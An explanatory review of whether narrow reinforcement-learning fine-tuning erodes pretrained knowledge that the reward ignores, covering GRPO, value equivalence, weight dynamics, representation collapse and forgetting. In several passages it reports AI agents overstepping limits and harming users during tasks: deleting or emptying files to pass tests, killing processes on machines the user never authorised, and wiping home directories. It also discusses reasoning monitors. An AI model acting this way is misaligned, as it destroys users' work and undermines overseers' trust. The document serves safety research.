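# Whether narrow reinforcement-learning fine-tuning erodes unrewarded world knowledge in pretrained models

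## The question and the concepts it rests on

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from a very large and varied collection, which gives it broad knowledge of the world, including which events tend to follow others. They then train it further for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward usually covers a small part of what the model learned in the first stage, and researchers disagree about what happens to the rest.

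A model pretrained on a lot of text about shared computer systems can explain that deleting a shared file harms the other people who use it. A developer might then train it on programming tasks and reward it only when the software tests pass. Some passing solutions delete the shared file and others don't, but all earn the same reward. The question is what this training does to the model's knowledge that deleting the file harms people.

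The example is only slightly simpler than real practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes a coding model trained by RL on real programming tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass. OpenAI also trained it to match human style and follow instructions, so its reward covered more than the one in the example. Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a command line, can damage files while passing tests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 shell-scripting tasks, each with one hidden test for the requested result and another for a particular harm. One task asks for a script that appends a second file to a first, without adding the same content again if it is run twice. An agent met that requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. Four strong agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but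 only 37% without causing the harm. Chen, Wei and colleagues chose tasks on which other models had already caused such harms, so the 37% figure is not an estimate for everyday work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), whose tasks were chosen less selectively, reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks.

### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning

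A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This process favours any knowledge that improves prediction, without anyone selecting what the network learns. For example, the network can learn that people send angry messages after someone deletes a shared file.

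Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of example outputs, written by people or other models, which the model learns to imitate. RL fine-tuning trains the model on its own outputs. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the algorithm weights the answers by their scores. In RL, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and training is on-policy when the samples come from the current model. Much current work uses verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes, for example by testing whether the final answer matches a known one or whether code passes its unit tests. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up as a simplified form of classical RL, in which each action appends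 one token to the text so far and the reward arrives only for the finished sequence.

Unrewarded knowledge is what a model learned in pretraining that does not affect its reward on the fine-tuning task. Whether a fact counts as unrewarded depends on the task. For example, if the tests in a coding task read a shared file, deleting the file makes them fail, so knowing what depends on it increases the reward.

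### The policy gradient and GRPO

The simplest RL method for language models is the policy gradient. For a prompt $x$ and $N$ sampled outputs, it takes small steps that lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th output, $T_i$ is that output's length, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The model gives that token probability $\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ at that point. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better the output scored than some baseline. Each step treats the samples and their advantages as fixed. A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. If every $A_i$ equals 1 and the outputs come from a file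 of examples, the formula becomes the SFT loss.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which according to *OR Else* (2026) first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper and later served at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. This spares the developer from training a second network to estimate the baseline, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The formula, in the form given by *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is

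$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ the number of answers in the group.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the same bug. Attempt A repairs the code and passes the tests. Attempt B also passes but deletes the shared file. Attempts C and D fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B each receive an advantage of +1 while C and D receive −1. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation, which gives about ±0.87.) *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed. In attempt B, the command that deletes the file gets the same advantage as the line that fixes the bug. If all four attempts had passed, every advantage would be zero and the reward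 would supply no signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. This would be true even if three of the four had deleted the file.

Standard GRPO adds two restraints. Clipping limits the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the model generated the sample, and a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, discourages drift from a reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that most current recipes set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty.

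### Where a change can sit, and what it can amount to

Training changes only a model's weights, but its effects can appear in later stages, from internal activations to actions. When the model works in a shared folder, its weights and input text produce internal activations, and a pattern in those activations may encode the fact that other people use the files. Such a pattern is called a representation. A readout is the computation that turns the representation into an answer or an action. One model can have several readouts, so the computation that answers "who would this deletion affect?" may differ from the one that picks the next command. The final stage is the action itself, which in this example is the command to delete.

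A difference at one of these places does not show what happened at the others. For mathematical reasoning, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) first asks whether outputs change during RL, then separately asks whether the internal representations change with them. For the shared file, training could have left the knowledge in any of three conditions.

| Outcome | If someone asks about the deletion | What the activations carry | What the agent does when deletion helps pass the tests |
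|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | It cannot name the harm, even with hints | Nothing about other users | Deletes the file |
| Harder to reach | It misses the harm at first, and names it after a better question or a little retraining | The information, perhaps fainter or in a changed form | Deletes the file, unless something in the task points to the harm |
| Kept but not acted on | It names the harm readily | The information | Deletes the file |

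The last column hardly varies, which is why watching the agent work is a poor way to find out which of these has happened.

Li and colleagues make similar distinctions and measure them. They trained small networks on artificial sequences for which they could calculate exactly what a perfect predictor must know, then trained them again on a reward that used only part of that information. They measured whether a linear rule could still recover the unused part, whether changing it changed the network's decisions, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for. They call information "rerouted" if it survives but no longer affects decisions, and "rescaled" if it survives and still affects them but accounts for less of the variation. Rescaling can overlap with the "harder to reach" outcome. In networks where the variance of the unused information had shrunk two-hundredfold, a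 linear rule fitted without restrictions still recovered it almost completely, but a new readout trained step by step learned it no faster than from an untrained network.

### What the usual instruments can detect

Most evidence on the question comes from benchmarks, probes and comparisons of weights.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is the only one of these instruments that measures behaviour directly. Comparing scores from before and after training can show that the model has become worse at a task, but not why. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) criticizes most analyses of RL for grading outputs without establishing what changed inside the model. A benchmark can also miss a change. For example, an agent may score the same on a quiz about file permissions after training but behave worse in a shared folder.

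A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether they carry a given piece of information. If a probe can tell activations recorded when a model works in shared folders from those recorded in private ones, the distinction is present in a readable form. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the information may have moved or changed format, so it matters whether researchers reuse an old probe or fit a new one. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of three open-weight models while the models judged whether an action broke a stated policy. The same probes still ranked unsafe actions well above chance when the models were choosing what to do. But pushing the activations toward a "block" verdict shifted the choice of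 action at most 3.6% as much as an equally strong push derived from the action choice itself.

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones shows how much training changed them and where, but not how the change affects what the model computes. Li and colleagues prove that one can transform the activations at some layer by any invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the next step, and leave the network's function exactly the same, although its internal statistics may look very different. Conversely, a small edit at a sensitive point in the network can change a decision.

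### Why the answer matters for safety

An agent that has lost its representation of a harm cannot foresee it. Neither questioning the agent about its plan nor monitoring its reasoning will reveal the harm, and a developer who wants the agent to avoid the harm must first teach it that the harm exists. If the agent still represents the harm but ignores it when choosing actions, people can question the agent, monitor it, or retrain it to take the harm into account.

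Agents can fail to act on knowledge that they show when questioned. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave computer-use agents tasks whose danger becomes apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, the agent must book a spa session for a pregnant client whose record advises against water above 38 °C, and another page gives the tub's temperature as 40 °C. Open-weight and flagship general-purpose models went through with such tasks in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the hazard in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22%, and when asked about the same screens, the agents flagged the harm. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6%, though for some this was partly because they also left harmless tasks unfinished. *ManagerBench* (2025) found a related gap in written scenarios, where models rated the harm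 of two options much as people did but still often chose the harmful one. Neither study compares a model before and after RL, so they do not establish what causes the gap between knowledge and action.

Monitoring and retraining have also worked to a degree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of destructive actions, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning did better on GPT-5.6 Sol than on its predecessor, because the newer model described its planned deletions more openly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed the reward for an earlier coding model. Codex models had been prone to destructive actions when they came across a user's edits, so OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during RL, and it rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This turned unrewarded knowledge, as the term is used here, into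 rewarded knowledge. The problem persists, although OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

Real incidents are often hard to classify. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines; it could not find them, picked three others without asking and killed the processes running there. The model later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone, so it could recognise the harm afterwards, but it is unclear whether it did so at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of user reports of file damage, found that the agent recognised the harm and apologised in 21% of them, which leaves the same question open. The Decoder reports a clearer case of unforeseen harm, in which GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories while trying to redirect a temporary folder. OpenAI called it an honest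 mistake. A model can know that losing a home directory is a disaster and still fail to foresee that its next command will delete one.

### Two opposed expectations

One view is that training on reward alone will erode knowledge it does not use. The loss above has no term for preserving that knowledge, and the weights that hold it also serve other purposes. If an update that helps with the tests also degrades the knowledge, the reward does not reflect the damage, so training on it will not repair it. RL theory calls the underlying idea value equivalence: a model of the world can be good enough for earning reward while being wrong about everything the reward leaves out. On this view, erosion will happen given enough training. Li and colleagues did produce it by training for 50,000 steps with strong weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. Under several objectives, information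 that neither the reward nor next-token prediction needed fell to about 1% of its original level or less.

The opposite expectation is that a short fine-tune should remove little. The model starts with its knowledge in place, and if a piece of knowledge doesn't affect the reward, the reward creates no pressure to remove it. Knowledge about shared files is presumably also connected to knowledge about files in general, which programming tasks use. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better than SFT at similar performance on the new task, which they attribute to on-policy RL's tendency to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Consistent with this, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared internal features and found that SFT created many new ones and erased others, while RL left most of the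 original ones in place.

An experiment by Clay and colleagues gives some support to the second view under harsh conditions. They trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%. When they used 10,000 varied prompts instead, both scores collapsed. The narrow training therefore mainly harmed performance in the domain it trained on. This evidence is limited because random rewards are an unusual way to train a model, and MMLU measures only what a model answers when asked.

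The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the reasons for them can both be true of the same training run. The first is that nothing in training protects the unrewarded knowledge, and the second is that nothing in training works to remove it. When both are true, the result depends on the length of the run, the overlap between old knowledge and new task, and any penalty for drifting. Both expectations also concern whether the knowledge survives, and it can survive without being of any use. In one of Li and colleagues' small networks, the part of the unused information that bears on the next token was 98% as recoverable after SFT as before, but the network's decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the unused information. RL without a drift penalty had a similar effect in some of the small networks, but in two pretrained language models it made the choice among equally rewarded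 answers depend far more strongly on that information.

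## What a reward gradient does to features the reward ignores

The argument that reward training removes unused knowledge comes from model-based RL, in which an agent plans with a learned model of its environment. The model predicts the reward and the next state for each action. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it only for the predictions needed for planning.

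A planner judges a policy $\pi$ by repeatedly applying a Bellman operator. The operator takes a function $f$, which gives each state an estimated value, and updates the estimate from the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi f(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma f(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$, if they produce the same updates:

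$$\mathcal{T}_\pi f = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi f \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

The tilde marks the operator computed with the second model. In the shared-folder example, a successful repair can leave a colleague's file intact or delete it. If both resulting states bring the same reward, now and later, they have the same value. A model that merges them into a single "tests pass" state then gives the same updates as a model that separates them, so training on reward and value would never reveal the difference.

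The freedom this leaves can be large. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free dimensions in its transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which a model that must work for every policy but only five independent value functions can still be undetermined in up to 100 of those dimensions. With ten functions, only the true model remains. In two small game worlds, models fitted to value produced better policies than models fitted to every transition, especially when model capacity was limited. Grimm and colleagues count DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero as an application of the principle, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the same idea, that models can leave out whatever the task does not involve.

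But value equivalence only allows a model to merge states. The true model is also value equivalent, for any choice of policies and functions, so whether an agent learns the true model or a simpler one depends on something else. For an agent that starts from random weights, the deciding factor is that it has to learn every distinction, and reward doesn't train it to learn the ones that don't affect reward. A pretrained language model already has those distinctions, so something during fine-tuning would have to remove them.

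### A network with two weights

A network with two weights shows when the reward gradient changes a feature that the reward ignores. Let $x$ be 1 in a shared folder and 0 in a private one. An encoder weight $w$ turns $x$ into an internal activation $wx$, and a readout weight $v$ turns the activation into an output $vwx$. A higher output makes the agent more likely to check who uses a file before deleting it.

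Let $c$ measure how much the average reward would rise if the output followed the feature a little more strongly. It is positive if checking in shared folders raises the reward, negative if checking lowers it, and zero if it makes no difference. Training with very small steps then gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = c\,w$$

The rate at which each weight changes depends on the other weight. If the network doesn't use the feature ($v=0$), the encoder weight gets no gradient. If the reward also doesn't depend on the feature, neither weight changes, and the network keeps the distinction however long training lasts. If the network does use the feature but $c=0$, individual batches change the weights, but these changes average to zero.

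The model learns to use a feature that correlates with reward. The readout grows from zero at the rate $cw$, and once it is nonzero, the encoder grows too. This is one reason pretrained knowledge can be useful to RL even if the model did not previously use it on the task.

Training makes a feature less likely to be used if using it lowers the reward. Suppose an agent with a limited number of steps makes four attempts at fixing a bug. Two attempts begin by checking who uses the file, and one of these passes while the other runs out of steps. The two attempts that skip the check both pass. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 and +0.58. The average advantage is −0.58 for attempts with the check and +0.58 for those without it, so the update makes checking less likely, although the developer never meant to penalise it.

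In the two-weight network, $c$ is now negative and the product $vw$ shrinks. Which of the two weights disappears depends on where they started, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w^2 - v^2\right) = 2w\,(cv) - 2v\,(cw) = 0$$

The difference between the squared weights stays constant. The derivation doesn't depend on the value of $c$, so the result holds even as $c$ changes when the model samples new answers. If the encoder weight starts at $w=1.0$ and the readout weight at $v=0.3$, the difference is 0.91. When the readout weight has fallen to 0, the encoder weight is $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954. If the starting values are swapped, the encoder weight falls to 0 instead.

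| Starting weights | Strength of the output, before and after | Encoder weight after | Readout weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=1.0$, $v=0.3$ | 0.3, then 0 | 0.954 | 0 |
| $w=0.3$, $v=1.0$ | 0.3, then 0 | 0 | 0.954 |

The two networks behave identically both before and after training. But the first network's internal activation still differs between shared and private folders, although its output no longer depends on the difference. In the second, the activation is 0 in every folder, so no readout could recover the distinction from it. If the reward favours skipping the check in shared folders more than elsewhere, training continues past this point. In the first network, the readout then turns negative and the encoder weight starts growing again, so the encoder weight never falls below 0.954.

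Suppose the first network has a second readout, with weight 0.8, for answering questions about the folder. Training on the coding task never uses this readout, so its weight stays the same. Its output falls from 0.8 to 0.763 because the encoder has shrunk slightly. The agent would still say that other people use the files, almost as strongly as before, but the fact would not affect whether it checks.

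### From two weights to a language model

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved a general form of this rule for networks whose neurons are linear or use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Training with infinitely small steps keeps the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights constant at every hidden neuron. If the initial weights are small, this difference starts near zero, so the two sums stay nearly equal.

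This suggests that a readout is usually weaker than the incoming weight. If a neuron has one incoming weight and many readouts, and the sums of squares balance, the incoming weight is larger than any single readout. The starting values of 1.0 and 0.3 above describe such a neuron if the squares of its other readouts add up to 0.91. Suppressing one of ten equal readouts would reduce the incoming weight by only about 5%. On this reasoning, knowledge with many uses should survive the suppression of one of them, and knowledge with a single use is more vulnerable.

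The calculation illustrates the effect in a linear model, and real models differ in several ways. For one, their layers may learn at different speeds. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a version of the two-weight network with several inputs and a separate learning rate for each layer. The constant quantity becomes $\eta_w v^2 - \eta_v w^2$, where $\eta_w$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates of the encoder and the readout. If the encoder starts at 1.0 and the readout at 0.3, the encoder ends at 0.316 when it learns ten times as fast as the readout, compared with 0.954 when the rates are equal. The solution also shows that when the encoder is large and the readout small, training first rescales the existing features and only later turns them towards the new task. The larger the imbalance, the slower this turn is.

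The optimiser matters as well. Most RL fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the extreme case both weights move at the same speed, so $w - v$ stays constant and the encoder ends at 0.7. Finite steps also break the exact rule, although Du and colleagues show for one simple problem that it holds approximately if the steps shrink over time. Despite these changes, the weight nearer to zero still tends to get there first.

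A language model also sees only some kinds of input during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a pretrained linear encoder and a new readout, both trained on labelled examples. As in the two-weight network, the encoder's gradient is proportional to the readout. It is also zero in any input direction that the training examples lack. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training examples and fits the readout to those changed features. The readout then no longer suits the features of other inputs, which have stayed the same.

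Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its readout on ten image-recognition tests. Fine-tuning the whole network gave higher accuracy on familiar kinds of image (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds (59% against 66%). When they fitted the readout first and then fine-tuned everything, the features changed 10 to 100 times less and the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images disappeared. RL on a language model resembles this two-step procedure, since the model starts with the readout it learned in pretraining. Later layers could still become mismatched with features that training doesn't update. For example, if every training task runs in a private sandbox, the parts of the network that respond only to shared folders get no updates, while later layers change.

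The idea that fine-tuning selects among features without deleting the rest has some theoretical support. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) analyses small networks that learn one task and then another, and identifies a regime in which the fine-tuned network relies on a sparse subset of the features from pretraining. The other features no longer affect the output, but the result does not imply that they are gone.

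### Weight decay and interference

Weight decay is the simplest process that can erode a feature the reward ignores. At each step it multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay coefficient. The reward gradient restores the weights that the task needs, while the others shrink. Given enough steps, this would remove any unrewarded knowledge that shares no weights with rewarded knowledge.

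In a typical fine-tune, with a learning rate $\eta$ of $3\times10^{-6}$ and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.01, each step shrinks a weight by three parts in a hundred million. Over 3,000 steps the weight shrinks by about 0.009%, and halving it would take 23 million steps. Shrinking it to 1% of its size in 50,000 steps, the length of the small-network runs in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, would require $\eta\lambda$ to be about 3,000 times larger. The result of those runs is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary fine-tune of a large model.

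Interference can act much faster. An update for one input changes the output for another because the two share weights. Suppose a rewarded and an unrewarded feature feed the same internal activation, with encoder weights of 1.0 and 0.5 respectively and a common readout of 0.3. A small step that raises the output for the rewarded feature by 1.09 units changes both that feature's encoder weight and the common readout. The change in the readout also raises the output for the unrewarded feature by 0.5 units, or 46% as much, although that feature was absent from the training example. Kunin and colleagues measure this overlap with the neural tangent kernel, a standard measure that multiplies the gradients of the two outputs weight by weight and adds up the products.

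In this example the second feature's own encoder weight doesn't change, so the interference alters how the network uses the feature but not how the feature is encoded. In a deep network the shared weights include early layers, and updating those can change the encoding too. Interference can also help, for instance when knowledge about files in general improves during coding tasks and knowledge about shared files improves with it.

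The clipping in PPO and GRPO offers limited protection. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a case where the network represents two situations by multiples of the same number. After clipping stops the updates from one situation, updates from the other still move the action's probability in the first, either past the clipping limit or back below its starting value. This interference increases as the network's internal representations of different situations become more alike.

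### Collapse of representations

In extreme cases, a network stops distinguishing between situations. Moalla and colleagues studied this in PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. They trained small networks from scratch on Atari games and simulated robots, for longer than usual, and counted how many directions were needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. The number fell in five of six games and seven of eight robot tasks. In some runs, nearly all the neurons became inactive, and the policy then gave the same almost random distribution over actions in every situation. Performance collapsed, and the network could no longer recover through further training.

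More passes over each batch of experience made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer passes if training went on long enough. A penalty on changes in the hidden layer prevented it in two of the games. Sparse rewards worsened the collapse when the policy shared its layers with the network that estimates future reward, because that network kept few distinctions when there was little reward to predict. GRPO has no such network, so sparse rewards cannot worsen the collapse in this way. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports a similar decline in UniZero, an agent that learns a world model for several Atari games at once.

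These collapses differ from the selective pruning that value equivalence suggests, because the networks also lost distinctions that the reward depended on. The networks were small, had no pretraining and lacked the normalisation layers and weight decay that language models use. The collapses show that long RL training can destroy representations, but not that fine-tuning a language model will do so.

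Later studies looked for signs of the same process in language models, mostly with a statistic called effective rank. It takes the share of variance $p_k$ along each independent direction of the activations and computes

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

The number of directions over which a model's representations vary can be summarized by a statistic that equals 10 when the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when it is all in one direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks this statistic across the training stages of Tülu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model. It rose during supervised fine-tuning and during training on preferred and rejected answers, then fell steadily during RL with verifiable rewards. The sampled answers also became less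 varied during RL, but the evidence is correlational.

In a separate test in the same work, Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in an OLMo 2 model, and its accuracy on a set of science questions dropped from 97% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy stayed at 96.6%. Much of the model's knowledge therefore lay in directions with little variance. A fall in effective rank could threaten that knowledge if these directions shrank, but not if a few others grew, so the statistic is hard to interpret on its own.

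Two experiments also make it unsafe to infer lost knowledge from a falling effective rank or a healthy model from a rising one, although neither used RL. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) repeatedly trained a small Qwen3 model on eight examples. The model's loss on other text became 75% worse than a healthy run's, yet its effective rank was almost twice as high. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that effective rank fell over successive rounds of SFT, whereas in Tülu it rose.

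### Conditions that favour pruning

The learning rate has the clearest experimental support. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that operated simple web pages. The model completed 49.1% of the test tasks before RL and 52.7% after RL at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a difference that could be due to chance. It completed 33.3% after RL at $1\times10^{-5}$ and none at $2\times10^{-5}$. Adding a moderate KL penalty at the highest rate prevented the damage entirely.

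The two harmful rates damaged the model in different ways. At $1\times10^{-5}$, the effective rank of a late layer fell from about 9 to near 1. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the rank did not collapse, but the model's most likely next token no longer matched that of the starting model. The second pattern resembles the network in the table above whose readout failed while its encoder survived, although here the damage was spread over the whole model. The first is harder to classify, because a fall to 1 need not mean that the other directions are gone. Wang found an effective rank of 1.06 in a middle layer of an undamaged model, where a single direction carried 99.5% of the variance. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the web agent, the rank fell to about 2 while the most likely next token stayed the same in 78% to 95% of cases. Gan and colleagues tested only web tasks, so their results show when RL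 damages a model but not how much unrewarded knowledge it loses.

The effect of a longer run depends on the kind of push on each weight. Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so 3,000 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ can move a weight of 0.02 by at most about 0.009, and only if every step pushes it in the same direction.

| Push on the weight | Approximate movement |
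|---|---|
| The same direction at every step, because using the feature costs reward | Up to 0.009 |
| A random direction at every step, because the reward is indifferent | 0.00016 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 0.000002 |

A consistent push could remove almost half the weight, while random pushes would change it by less than 1% and weight decay would change it by far less than that. In a run 100 times as long, the random movement would be only 10 times as large, because random pushes mostly cancel. The decay would be about 100 times as large but would still remove less than 1% of the weight. A longer run alone therefore causes little pruning at ordinary settings. It causes much more when combined with a high learning rate, heavy decay or a consistent push to shrink the weight.

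A steady penalty is probably the most important of these for knowledge of consequences. Step limits and penalties on long answers are common, and they reduce the reward for looking up who uses a file, asking for permission or choosing a slower and safer command. The reward then discourages avoiding harm, even if no part of it measures harm. By the two-weight calculation, training should usually weaken the link from the knowledge to the action first. The knowledge itself is most at risk when the model encodes it weakly and has no other use for it.

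## Why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

Researchers often measure the effect of training by comparing a model's output probabilities before and after, because users see the model's outputs and not its weights. By this measure, RL usually changes a model much less than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in *RL's Razor* that this is why RL causes less forgetting. Later studies also found that RL stays closer to the starting model, but they reached different conclusions about whether the closeness itself protects older abilities.

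### KL divergence in two directions

The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outputs, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The sum weights each output by $p$, so the value depends on which distribution comes first.

Suppose a base model can respond to a coding prompt in three ways. Answer A fixes the bug and has probability 0.30. Answer B fixes it by deleting a shared file and has probability 0.10. Answer C fails and has probability 0.60. After training, A has probability 0.7425, B has 0.2475 and C has 0.01. KL(new‖base) is then 0.86, while KL(base‖new) is 2.09. If C's probability fell to zero, KL(new‖base) would rise only to 0.92, but KL(base‖new) would become infinite, because the base model gives C probability 0.60 and the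 new model would never produce it.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also fine-tuned OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT they used the same prompts with solutions from other models. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions, GPT-4o answered the chemistry questions, and the robot model RT-1 supplied successful pick-ups.

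Six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks were used to measure forgetting in the language models: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, WinoGrande and HumanEval. Together they test common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. HellaSwag comes closest to testing knowledge of consequences, since the model must choose the ending that best continues a description of an everyday event. The robot was tested on an older ability, opening and closing drawers.

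Comparing two single runs could mislead, because a high learning rate may teach the new task faster and also do more damage. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings. For each method, they drew a curve through the best models, showing how much older ability remained at each level of performance on the new task. The curves were nearly flat for RL but fell for SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, the older abilities partly survived SFT at moderate accuracy on the new task but deteriorated quickly at higher accuracy. SFT on chemistry showed a similar trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, although the larger ones started from higher scores.

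These curves show each method at its best, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the SFT solutions all came from other models, so the experiment doesn't show how RL compares with other kinds of SFT.

### What predicts forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would take too much compute with language models. They instead built a small task called ParityMNIST from a collection of handwritten digits. The network may label a digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct labels for a picture of a 4. As in language tasks, many different output distributions are equally good. They first trained a small network on 500 images from this task and 500 from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting by how much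 accuracy it lost on clothing.

One SFT condition labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any label of the right parity. Pretraining had used random labels of the right parity, so an ideally pretrained network would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. Training that network to use a single label would produce a KL(new‖base) of ln 5, or 1.61. Training it to use two labels would produce a KL of 0.92, and RL would not need to change it at all.

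For each possible predictor, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

| Difference between the base and the new network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) on the digits | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |
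| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Forgetting followed a single curve across all the methods when plotted against KL(base‖new), but a separate curve for each training objective when plotted against the change in activations. Forgetting sometimes occurred after small weight changes and was sometimes absent after large ones. The sparsity of RL's weight updates could not explain the result either, because the sparsity vanished when Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise number format. In the language models, KL(base‖new) fit forgetting less closely (R² = 0.71), which they attribute to noise in their estimates.

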